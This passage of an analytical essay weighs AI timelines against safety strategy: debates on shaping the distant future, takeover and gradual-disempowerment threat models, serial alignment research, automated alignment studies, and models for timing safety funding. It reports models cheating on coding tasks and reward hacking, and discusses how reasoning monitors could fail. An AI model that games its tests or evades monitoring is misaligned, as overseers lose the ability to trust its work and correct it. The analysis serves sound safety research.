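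Erdil thinks the values people hold at any time depend mostly on the technology and economy of that time. People's actions can have a lasting effect on which languages or religions survive, but much less effect on how later generations live and work. He therefore advises giving distant effects less weight. His reason is that nobody can predict how to improve the distant future, not that it matters less.

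If he is right, this is a serious problem for Taylor and MacAskill's advice to work on improving the future after AI arrives, because their estimates cover about a century. It is a much smaller problem for someone trying to prevent an AI takeover in 2045, which is less than 20 years away. Working on that now is like working in 2007 to influence 2026. Giving What We Can has existed for almost that long, and its members still give money in the way its founders intended.

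Detailed plans can fail over much shorter periods, though. Before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks. According to Erdil, there were fewer in all six years of the war. The forecast didn't allow for how inaccurate night bombing would be or how well firefighters could limit the damage. Erdil prefers better institutions and more flexibility to a detailed plan for AI. The example also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a good fire service was worth having whether or not the forecast was right.

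Patel replied that people in the past had changed the distant future. British abolitionists in the 1700s persuaded their country that slavery was wrong, and the British Empire then used its power to end the practice. He argued that without the abolitionists, slavery might still be common.

Erdil thought slavery would have ended anyway, because the Industrial Revolution changed people's values and made forced labour inefficient. Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s even though Britain couldn't have forced it to. Plantation owners had used slaves for work so dangerous that hardly anyone would do it for pay, and that kind of work became a smaller part of the economy. Patel answered with ancient Rome, where perhaps 20% of people were slaves and many of them did other kinds of work. A historian had told him that slavery there grew because the economy was advanced, and collapsed when the economy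 became simpler.

Neither man's examples are conclusive. Serfdom ended in Russia without British pressure, but that doesn't show the abolitionists made no difference in the places Britain controlled. Economic development didn't reduce slavery in Rome, but Rome never had an industrial revolution. The dispute also leaves out timing. If the abolitionists only brought the end of slavery forward by 30 years, they still spared a generation from it. Someone working on AI could likewise do a lot of good without changing the final outcome.

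Patel also pointed out that Erdil's account makes the values of AI more important. Erdil believes that people became freer to act on their natural preference for equality as they grew richer. If so, AI systems that come to control most of the world's wealth will be freer to act on whatever values their developers gave them.

### When trade turned into conquest

Patel also raised the East India Company, which came to India to trade and relied heavily on Indian workers. It could have kept trading with the Mughals, but it took over. The Spanish in the Americas also depended on local labour, and they were divided. Cortés had to break off his conquest to fight a Spanish force sent to arrest him. On this evidence, AI systems could end up ruling us even if they were part of our economy and in conflict with one another. Patel thought they might cooperate more easily than the conquistadors did, because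 many would be copies of the same model.

Erdil accepted that AI systems could take over if they were powerful enough and agreed to do it. But he argued that great power doesn't always lead to conquest, since the United States could easily invade Guatemala but doesn't. He also doubted that AI systems would see themselves as one group, any more than young people join together to rob the old. His main reason for doubting a takeover was that current models showed no sign of wanting one. When Patel mentioned OpenAI research in which models planned to cheat on coding tasks, Erdil compared them to students who find the answers printed on the back of the test.

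Guatemala is a weaker example than the East India Company. The United States would gain little from invading a neighbour that already trades with it, but the Company also had little to gain from conquest until it became cheap and profitable. Erdil didn't try to explain why AI would refrain from conquest when the Company hadn't. His argument therefore depends largely on AI's values, which he judged from the models of early 2025. If later models have worse values, trade and law may not restrain them for long.

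### Losing control without a war

People could also lose control peacefully. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments, markets and culture serve people partly because they need people. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI fills these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people. Competition makes this hard to stop, because a company or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. Each step could be legal and even popular, and no AI system would have to plan a takeover.

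Patel raised a similar worry with Erdil and Besiroglu, that people might see they were outmatched and accept "meager concessions" instead of fighting. Besiroglu was much less worried about a peaceful transition, because people might benefit from a far larger economy even if AI made the important decisions. Erdil doubted that biological humans would stay in charge forever even without AI. He agreed with Hanson that many fears about AI are really fears of rapid change.

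These replies show that losing control need not make people worse off, but they don't explain why institutions that no longer needed people would keep sharing wealth with them. Much depends on who owns the AI. Erdil describes AI systems receiving almost all income, but under present law that income would go to the systems' owners. People could live well without working if most of them owned a share, but if a few companies owned nearly everything, everyone else would depend on tax-funded benefits that they had little power to demand.

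Narayanan and Kapoor answer differently because they expect people to remain in charge. They think more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, and that keeping control isn't especially hard. Competition could undermine human control too, if companies with fewer human supervisors have lower costs. Laws could require supervision, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments may stop making such laws on people's behalf.

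Gradual disempowerment matters more if automation is slow, because a sudden takeover is less likely and institutions have more time to drift away from serving people. This risk also gives governments a reason to decide who will own and tax AI while they still need most people's work.

### Early decisions that last

Early decisions are useful only if they last, and some do. American air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such persistence as a reason for caution. They warn that early AI rules can lock in categories that turn out to be wrong, for example by treating all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk when some only convert scanned documents into text.

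Besiroglu was less sure that anything digital would last, and noted how quickly web links stop working. Patel replied that writing things down can slow change, as with English, which has changed much less since literacy became common than it did before. Erdil conceded that giving today's AI bad values might affect the future, though he doubted that people could influence much of what they care about this way.

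If early decisions do last, people can influence the future more than Besiroglu thinks, but they still have to know which decisions are good. Someone in the 1500s with the power to keep a law in place for 500 years might well have chosen a terrible one. Erdil's suggestions allow for the risk of choosing badly. He would try to make current AI systems value happiness and dislike suffering, and would build up society's ability to step in later if something went wrong, though he admitted that he didn't know how to do the latter. The technical experts in government, incident reports and early-warning systems that Narayanan and Kapoor propose would be a reasonable start.

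## Does alignment research need years that cannot be compressed?

With enough money, a government can build a technical staff and an incident database within a few years. Alignment research may be harder to speed up. If each discovery depends on the one before it, extra money and people will barely help, and researchers will mostly need more years, which they would have if advanced AI arrived late.

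### Foundational research and work on present models

Foundational research is the search for principles that would apply to any sufficiently capable AI. Some researchers are working on theories of agency, to explain what it means for a system to have goals, form concepts or trust another system. Others work on learning theory, to explain how training shapes what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. A third aim is a formal guarantee, a proof that a training method makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare given enough training and data. According to Resolution, a non-profit that started in 2026 to work on alignment theory, mathematicians have proved such guarantees for some algorithms that learn from rewards but not for neural networks.

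Work on present models is more like repair. Researchers train a model to stop agreeing with users' false beliefs, for example, or to refuse harmful requests, and can often tell from tests within a day whether the method works. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, belongs to both kinds of work, because researchers examine present models but hope to find general principles.

### Serial and parallel research

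In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares, a leader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained why foundational research might need more calendar time. Many people can do parallel research at once, but serial research has steps that must be done in order, so adding people cannot shorten it below a minimum number of years.

In Soares's toy model, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of these as separate five-year projects, and the other 100 consist of four lines of work that take 25 years each. Forty researchers could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the slow lines and 36 on the rest. If the field hired another 144, it could finish all the five-year projects in five years, but the slow lines would still take 25. Soares was criticising safety researchers who speed up AI to have better systems to study. If AGI is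 26 years away and they bring it two years closer, it arrives before the slow lines are finished.

Soares thinks that observing how existing models behave can mostly be done in parallel, while finding the right concepts mostly has to be done in sequence. He argues that scientific fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas until a generation that learned those ideas when young can replace them. A field that needed three such replacements could hardly complete them in five years.

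Suppose a theory of agency needs five steps of three years each. It takes fifteen years whether ten people work on it or a thousand. If AI halves the length of every step, it takes seven and a half. But AI may speed up only part of each step. Let *n* be the number of steps, *d* the years each one takes, *a* the share of a step that AI can speed up, and *s* how many times faster that share becomes. The total time is then:

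**T = n × d × (1 − a + a/s)**

Suppose AI speeds up the calculations and experiments, which take a third of each step, by a factor of ten, but people still need as long as ever to find the right question. The five steps would then take 10.5 years. Even if the calculations and experiments took no time at all, the steps would still take ten years.

The table gives the chance of finishing before AI arrives, on Ord's forecast and on Kokotajlo's from July, interpolated as before.

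| Help from AI | Years needed | Chance of finishing in time, Ord | Chance of finishing in time, Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Just under 50% | Under 10% |
| A third of each step goes ten times faster | 10.5 | 57% | 24% |
| Every step takes half as long | 7.5 | 70% | 36% |

If Kokotajlo's forecast is right, the programme probably finishes too late in every row. If Ord's is right, it has a roughly even chance of finishing in time without help from AI, and a good chance with it.

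The number of steps that must be done in order isn't fixed, though. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that better tools can let people do steps at the same time that they used to do one after another. Engineers improving a robot factory normally have to build and test each change before trying the next, but with an accurate simulator they could test many changes at once. Nobody has built a comparable tool for testing concepts.

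Readers of Soares's note also doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. Rough practical methods might be good enough to align AI of about human ability, which could then help to align its successors. These methods would have to stay ahead of the AI at every stage, so the plan depends on a slow takeoff. If Forethought is right that takeoff will be slower when AI arrives late, a late arrival helps this plan as well as the search for a complete theory.

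### What a new kind of AI would do to today's methods

The other argument for foundational research if advanced AI is decades away is that AI may work differently by then. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, already considers today's training and control methods "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". If another architecture replaces the transformer, how much of today's work remains useful will depend on what each method needs from the AI. The last column below is a judgement, since nobody can test it yet.

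| Method | What it relies on | If AI has a new basic design |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the part of a model's internal activity that makes it refuse requests | How one kind of network represents refusal | Researchers must look for an equivalent, which may not exist |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Models that reason in readable words | Useless if they reason in another form |
| Training on preferred answers | Outputs that people or programs can rank | Probably still works |
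| Behavioural audits | Behaviour that testers can observe | Still works, with new tests |
| Learning theory | Assumptions about how a system learns | Still holds if the new system meets those assumptions |
| Theories of agency | A system that pursues goals | Still holds, if the theory was right |

Practical methods can outlast the systems they were developed on. In 2017, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, on Atari games and simulated robots. It is now the main alignment technique for language models. Changing designs are therefore a strong argument against methods that depend on one network's internals, but only a weak argument against training and testing in general.

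Theories can be wrong from the start, too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. People theorising about superintelligence can't yet run experiments on one, so some knowledge may have to wait until capable systems exist. As an example, one reader of Soares's note said that researchers could make no sense of the internal workings of early image-recognition networks, but could mostly understand those of larger networks trained on richer images.

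Jeremy Gillen of Resolution sees the lack of experiments as a reason to do theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he points out that, unlike most engineers, people who build AI can't reason precisely about conditions their designs have never met. He is surely right that this ability would be valuable. It is unclear whether anyone can develop it before the systems exist, and there is little evidence so far that they can.

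### Why MIRI scaled back its research

From 2013, MIRI concentrated on theories of agency. Between 2017 and 2020 it put most of its effort into a new programme that involved much more engineering, but in December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) prioritised policy and public communication, including work towards an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It had become more doubtful that technical research would succeed in time unless policy gave the field more years. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

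In June 2024 MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team because Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision had taken up much of his research time that year.

This is weaker evidence against theory than it looks. The programme that Soares called a failure was the engineering-heavy one, and MIRI closed the theory team because of a deadline. In a discussion of its fundraiser (MIRI, 2025), a MIRI employee speaking personally still thought the team had been an excellent investment at the time. Someone with Erdil's forecast could accept MIRI's reasons and keep funding the team, since the deadline would be a decade further off. One reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why MIRI would stop funding the research it wanted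 to buy time for.

But the team had worked for eleven years, and MIRI wrote in its own update that the whole field, itself included, had made little progress relative to what was needed. Soares and Yudkowsky think people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. If they are right, another twenty years of ordinary human theorising might not be enough either.

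Several members of the old team, including Demski, have since joined Gillen at Resolution. He says their work, like most AI safety research, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence.

### Money for theory, and the wait for results

Funding for alignment research has grown much larger. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 that UK fund, the Alignment Project, had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and chose 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. The grants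 are too recent to have produced much, and not all of them support foundational work.

Resolution has more funding. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. (Coefficient Giving is Open Philanthropy's new name.) MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, so the base alone would have paid for all of MIRI's work for at least fourteen years. Much of the money will go to AI and computing, though, and it will fund experiments as well as theory.

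None of this shows that theory works. Resolution itself says that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their most advanced models. It says this is partly because the groups are small, so they can't afford the engineering and rarely exchange ideas. If separate groups share results every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will share results only a handful of times before it arrives. Putting them in one building would shorten the gaps between research steps, but they would still have to complete every step.

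### What automated researchers have done

If AI can take over alignment research, people could leave much of the slow work until it does. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI attempt this research on ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

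For each failure, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier papers, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked its scores on three to five safety tests, and tried again. The experimenters rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and kept one safety test per failure hidden.

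The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. In four cases the larger model came from a different family, so the methods can carry over from one language model to another, though that is a smaller step than carrying over to a new kind of AI.

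Twenty-eight human researchers who had published on these problems each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, and starting them from a human idea made no difference to their scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck.

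In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

In the main study, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. People add less by doing work that AI can do this cheaply, which is a reason to move human researchers towards foundational research regardless of when advanced AI arrives.

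### Why the result may not extend to concepts

Each of the ten failures already had a name, a definition and a set of tests, so the AI researchers didn't have to work out what deception is or find a failure that nobody had thought of. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result better.

They also relied on ideas people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single 2023 paper. When the experimenters removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once. An AI that quickly searches known methods is very useful, but the steps in Soares's slow lines of work have no literature to search.

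Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow even on practical problems. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days, and a researcher who needs many such runs can't try hundreds of methods in a weekend. Work on current models would then become more serial as models improve.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the British institute, gives a more general reason for doubt. It separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future model. On some fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Training AI to produce research that people approve of will therefore tend to leave the mistakes people don't notice. Present models already give cause for concern, because Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when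 Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks.

Combining evidence is one of the fuzzy tasks. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all three pass it is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they rest on the same mistaken assumption and fail together. AI systems that do research and were trained the same way are likely to share assumptions, so a thousand of their studies may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

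Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote this warning, now leads research at Resolution, which is betting on automation anyway. Resolution argues that theory provides a second check on AI's work. A false proof is easier to catch than a misleading experiment, and models have recently begun to produce new mathematics. But Resolution accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. In the formula, choosing the question and checking the answer belong to the share of each step that AI can't yet speed up.

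### Starting now or waiting for better AI

Suppose AI can't help with the five-step theory until 2036. A team that starts in 2027 will have finished three steps by then, and if AI halves the time each remaining step takes, the team will finish in 2039. A team that waits until 2036 to start will finish in mid-2043. Both will finish in time if transformative AI arrives in 2045, but only the first will if it arrives in 2040, Erdil's latest median. If AI makes each step ten times faster instead of twice as fast, starting early saves less than a year instead of four and a half years.

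The option-value argument for postponing slow work is therefore strong only if AI becomes very good at conceptual research well before it becomes dangerous, and the evidence for that is poor. A funder who expects long timelines can reasonably pay for more foundational research now, despite its weak record, because the work may be impossible to speed up later and costs little compared with what companies spend on AI. The case for spending most of the money on it is much weaker, because nobody knows whether today's theories describe the right kind of system, and they can be tested only on present models.

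Some results would change these odds. Theorists could publish a prediction about when systems of a new design will misbehave, before anyone has trained one. If that prediction and a similar one for the next design both came true, there would be much less reason to worry about studying the wrong thing. If such predictions kept failing, that would suggest waiting for the real systems.

To test whether AI can automate conceptual research, experimenters would need a problem that people have solved but that does not appear in the AI's training data. They could train a model only on work published before some important idea, then see whether it finds the idea and how long it takes. They could also repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison but give the human researchers weeks to revise their methods.

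Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch. If a leading company then changes how it trains its models because of a theoretical result, it will be the first time theory has had that effect. Two years without a breakthrough would be harder to interpret, because Soares's 25-year lines of work would also look like that near the beginning.

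## How much the field could grow by the 2040s, and when to spend

If AI arrives in the 2040s, most of the people who will be working on its safety by then haven't joined the field yet. A funder who expects this could train people and invest her money now, and leave most of the direct work to a larger and richer field. Whether that is a good plan depends on how fast the field can grow, how likely AI is to arrive before it has grown, and how much good an extra dollar or researcher will do once it has.

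### The size of the field in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at organisations concerned with AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The equivalent estimate for 2022 was 400, but comparing the two exaggerates the growth because later searches found people the first count had missed. In the revised figures, the number of technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025.

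The count is rough. It leaves out most Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. It lists 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, though one of the center's members would count about 18. It also lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though perhaps only a quarter of them work on relevant topics.

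Conference papers suggest that the wider field is growing faster. Using titles and abstracts, a language model classified 9 of the 2,701 papers (0.3%) accepted by three leading AI conferences in 2019 as safety research. For the first two of those conferences in 2026, it classified 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) as safety research. About 16% of the 2026 safety papers had an identifiable link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with 5 of the 9 in 2019, so most of the growth is coming from researchers who would not be in the staff count.

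Funding has grown faster than staff. The field spent about $9 million in 2017. The donors listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and should give about $1.85 billion in 2026, with some double counting. The 2026 figure includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants for this work.

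More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. (The $12 million mentioned earlier for 2024 covered a narrower set of projects.) The July edition of *AI safety funder bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had all been in the field for years. AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors.

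### Nineteen years of compound growth

Much of the field's funding has come from the effective altruism community, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Forethought reports that the community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. The table starts with a field of 1,100 people in 2026 and applies annual growth rates of 10%, 25%, and the 21% for technical staff.

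| Growth per year | People in 2030 | People in 2038 | People in 2045 | Growth by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,600 | 3,500 | 6,700 | 6 times |
| 21% | 2,400 | 10,800 | 41,000 | 37 times |
| 25% | 2,700 | 16,000 | 76,000 | 69 times |

If AI arrives in 2030, the growth rate makes little difference, because the field will be small either way. But by 2045, the field would be eleven times as large at the highest growth rate as at the lowest.

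None of these figures is a forecast. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), Ord pointed out that a movement can grow exponentially only until it has recruited the people who are easiest to reach. After that it levels off. If at most 10,000 people would ever do this work, a field that would otherwise grow by 25% a year would slow as it approached that limit. It would have about 9,000 people in 2045, eight times its present size instead of 69 times.

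A ceiling on the field's size also makes early recruitment less valuable in the long run. Doubling the field today would make it 76% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise have been, but only 6% larger in 2045, because most of the available people would have joined by then anyway. The usual argument that longer timelines favour recruitment assumes the field will still have plenty of room to grow.

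Ord warned that growing too fast could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. Forethought accepts these risks but thinks a lower assumed growth rate can account for them. The reduction may need to be large. If the field has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has only a 56% chance of lasting until 2045, and growth of 10% a year would multiply its expected size by 3.4 by then, instead of 6. A few failed predictions about when AI will arrive could make a collapse more likely.

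The field is also short of experienced people to supervise newcomers. Plenty of people want to join. Fellowships in AI safety research expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the safety organisations employed in 2025, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, explains that the organisation can hire only so many people early in their careers before it needs more managers.

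Coefficient Giving has the same difficulty spending its money. The post estimated that each new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for another fund was puzzled, because he could immediately name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million. The reply was that some of them might not be good enough value and others were waiting for review. If so, part of the field's money is being saved because nobody has had time to spend it.

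### Three models of when to work and spend

Ord's essay compared five effects. One of them, nearsightedness, favours waiting, because people working long before a danger arrives may choose the wrong problem or the wrong way to solve it. The other four favour starting early:

- Course setting, or working out which direction to take.
- Self-improvement, such as gaining skills or political influence that last.
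- Growth, through investment, fundraising or recruitment.
- Serial depth, when each stage of the work has to wait for the one before.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on the first three and leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades. He thought it plausible that early research on specific risks would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much.

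This advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. An expert survey at the time gave a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the leading researchers. Someone who now expects such AI in 2045 has only 19 years left, so even a late forecast is a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2014. The decade Ord set aside for growth and direction is also over.

He later added a reason to do research earlier, which he had learned from a colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work for AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work for AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"). He assumed that each doubling of total effort on a problem adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra unit of work therefore does more good if AI arrives soon, as in Delaney's neglectedness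 argument.

His first model compares the direct value of the two kinds of work:

**Value of soon work / value of later work = (pₛ / pₗ) × (nₛ / nₗ) × (rₗ / rₛ)**

Here *p* is the probability of each period, *n* is how useful today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total effort the problem will ever receive. The subscripts mean soon and later. Researchers at the institute gave estimates, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplying them gives 3.3, so by these estimates work for early arrival does about three times as much good as work for later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely.

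The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in effort today is still a 1% increase when AI arrives. The total future effort no longer matters, and *h*, the effort so far, takes its place:

**Value of soon work / value of later work = (pₛ / pₗ) × (hₗ / hₛ)**

The median estimate for the second ratio was 3, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. On that estimate, work for late arrival was worth about 1.5 times as much as work for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He concluded that work for late arrival is useful mainly because it attracts more people and money, and that people doing it should aim to do so.

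The result depends on how likely AI is to arrive in the earlier period, assuming it arrives in one of the two. With the other medians held fixed, work for late arrival comes out ahead in both models if that probability is below about 6%, and work for early arrival does if it is above 25%. Between those figures, the two models give different results.

The earlier period ended in 2035. Even Erdil's April 2025 forecast put the chance of arrival by then at about 30%, which is above both thresholds. But this comparison uses estimates from 2015, when 20 years of that period remained rather than the nine left now, and the individual guesses varied widely. Estimates of the total effort ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30.

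In the growth table, a field of 76,000 people is eleven times as large as a field of 6,700, but reaching that size takes about 6.1 doublings from the present size instead of 2.6. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption about doublings, the faster growth would therefore add only 2.3 times as much to the chance of success.

The most detailed of the three models, from Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022), covers the spending of a single hypothetical funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, then about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, much like Yudkowsky's logistic success curve.

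A computer program then searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over every date AI might arrive. It accounts for how fast the money grows, how quickly returns diminish, how expensive influence becomes as others compete for it, and the risk of some other catastrophe. The table gives the best average annual spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money.

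| Difficulty of making AI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row shows ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures for the same case in different places. They estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year, so they thought it should spend faster in every case, including the latest and hardest.

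A later expected date for AI always lowers the best spending rate. A hard problem calls for faster spending than an easy one if AI is expected in 2030, but slower spending if it is expected in 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve is the likely reason. A funder with 28 years can save until she has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, while a funder with eight years has to try to reach it immediately.

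The timing of spending also matters less if AI arrives late. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improves the chance of success by about 39% in relative terms if the median arrival date is 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% if the median is 2050 and the problem is hard.

Cook and Corlouer say that their model handles other people's research poorly, which matters most for long timelines. Their inputs are also out of date. They named the FTX Foundation as one of the movement's important funders, but the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Giving of $1.85 billion would have been 46% of the $4 billion they started with, more than they recommended in any of their scenarios. But the money available has also grown, so the field may be spending a much smaller share than 46%.

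### A rule for saving

A simpler calculation captures most of the choice. Let *g* be the yearly growth of saved resources and *F(t)*, as before, the chance that AI arrives within *t* years. Let *D(t)* be the number of dollars it will take in *t* years to do as much good as one dollar does now. Saving for *t* years is better than spending now if:

**(1 + g)^t × (1 − F(t)) > D(t)**

The left side is what a saved dollar will be worth, multiplied by the chance that there is still time to use it. *D* is above 1 if the best projects already have funding by the time the dollar is spent. It can also be above 1 because organisations need time to hire and expand, which is why Coefficient Giving thinks money is worth more received today than in two years. *D* is below 1 if funders learn a lot about what to fund. Ord's 2014 guess about specific research would put *D* at 0.1 or less.

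The next table gives the left side for two forecasts. The one with shorter timelines is Kokotajlo's from July 2026 (54% within five years and 74% within ten). The one with longer timelines uses the shape of Erdil's April 2025 forecast but counts the years from today (15% within five years and 30% within ten).

| Growth per year | Years saved | Early-leaning forecast | Late-leaning forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
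| 5% | 5 | 0.59 | 1.08 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.42 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.74 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
| 25% | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |
| 25% | 10 | 2.42 | 6.52 |

For a funder whose investments grow by 5% a year after inflation, a dollar saved for ten years is worth 42 cents on the early-leaning forecast, so saving makes sense only if a dollar will do at least 2.4 times as much good by then. On the late-leaning forecast it is worth $1.14, but a fall of just over 12% in what a dollar can achieve would wipe out that gain.

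Saving for ten years is worthwhile only if resources grow faster than their effectiveness falls, by a margin of about 14 percentage points a year on the early-leaning forecast and 4 on the late-leaning one. A late forecast therefore makes saving much easier to justify, but isn't enough on its own. If a more crowded field halves the good done by an extra dollar over those ten years, saving at a 5% or 10% annual return is worse than spending now under both forecasts.

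Growth of 25% a year would make waiting better than spending now on both forecasts, but few investments grow that fast for ten years. Recruitment might, while there are still enough people to recruit and to supervise the newcomers. The prospect of such growth is therefore a better reason to train people than to build up an endowment, and it supports some kinds of training even if AI comes early. Someone who starts a one-year fellowship today can expect to complete 2.7 of her first five working years before AI arrives on the early-leaning forecast, and 4.4 on the late-leaning one. If she starts a six-year doctorate instead, she can expect to complete 1.5 and 3.7. The doctorate reduces her useful time by 45% on the first forecast but only 17% on the second, and it may well make her more than 17% better at the work.

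Direct work and training also depend on each other, so a funder who paid only for recruitment might soon have little work for recruits to do. Ord noted that a movement would find it extremely hard to keep going if its work stayed abstract for too long, and that early research can give a subject enough academic credibility to attract many more researchers.

The rule counts money as worthless once AI arrives, which is slightly too pessimistic, because funders may get some warning and spend their savings quickly. Cook and Corlouer found that this would help a great deal, but they assumed that a funder could spend only 10% of their money in a six-month warning or 20% in a year, so most of the savings would still go unused. If takeoff is slow enough for funders to hire AI researchers, as Forethought hopes, they could spend much more of their savings.

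### Money that depends on the value of AI companies

The rule also assumes that savings grow at the same rate whenever AI arrives. That is probably wrong for shares in today's leading AI companies, which Forethought expects to be worth most if AI arrives early.

Suppose a funder holds $100 million in AI shares. Within ten years, there is a 30% chance that AI arrives and the shares rise to $500 million, and a 70% chance that it doesn't and they fall to $70 million. Their expected value is $199 million, which is growth of about 7% a year. But the $500 million would come too late to spend on preparing for AI, so the funder should count only the 70% chance of having $70 million, which has an expected value of $49 million. If she spent the money now, she could use the full $100 million. A diversified fund growing at a steady 5% a year would give her $114 million by the same calculation, because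 it would hold its value in the cases where she still had time to spend it.

These invented numbers make the shares look worse than they may be, because the price might rise years before AI arrives and she could sell some of them then. Still, anyone saving in case AI arrives late should use the growth she expects *if AI hasn't arrived yet*, which for AI shares may be far below the average across all scenarios.

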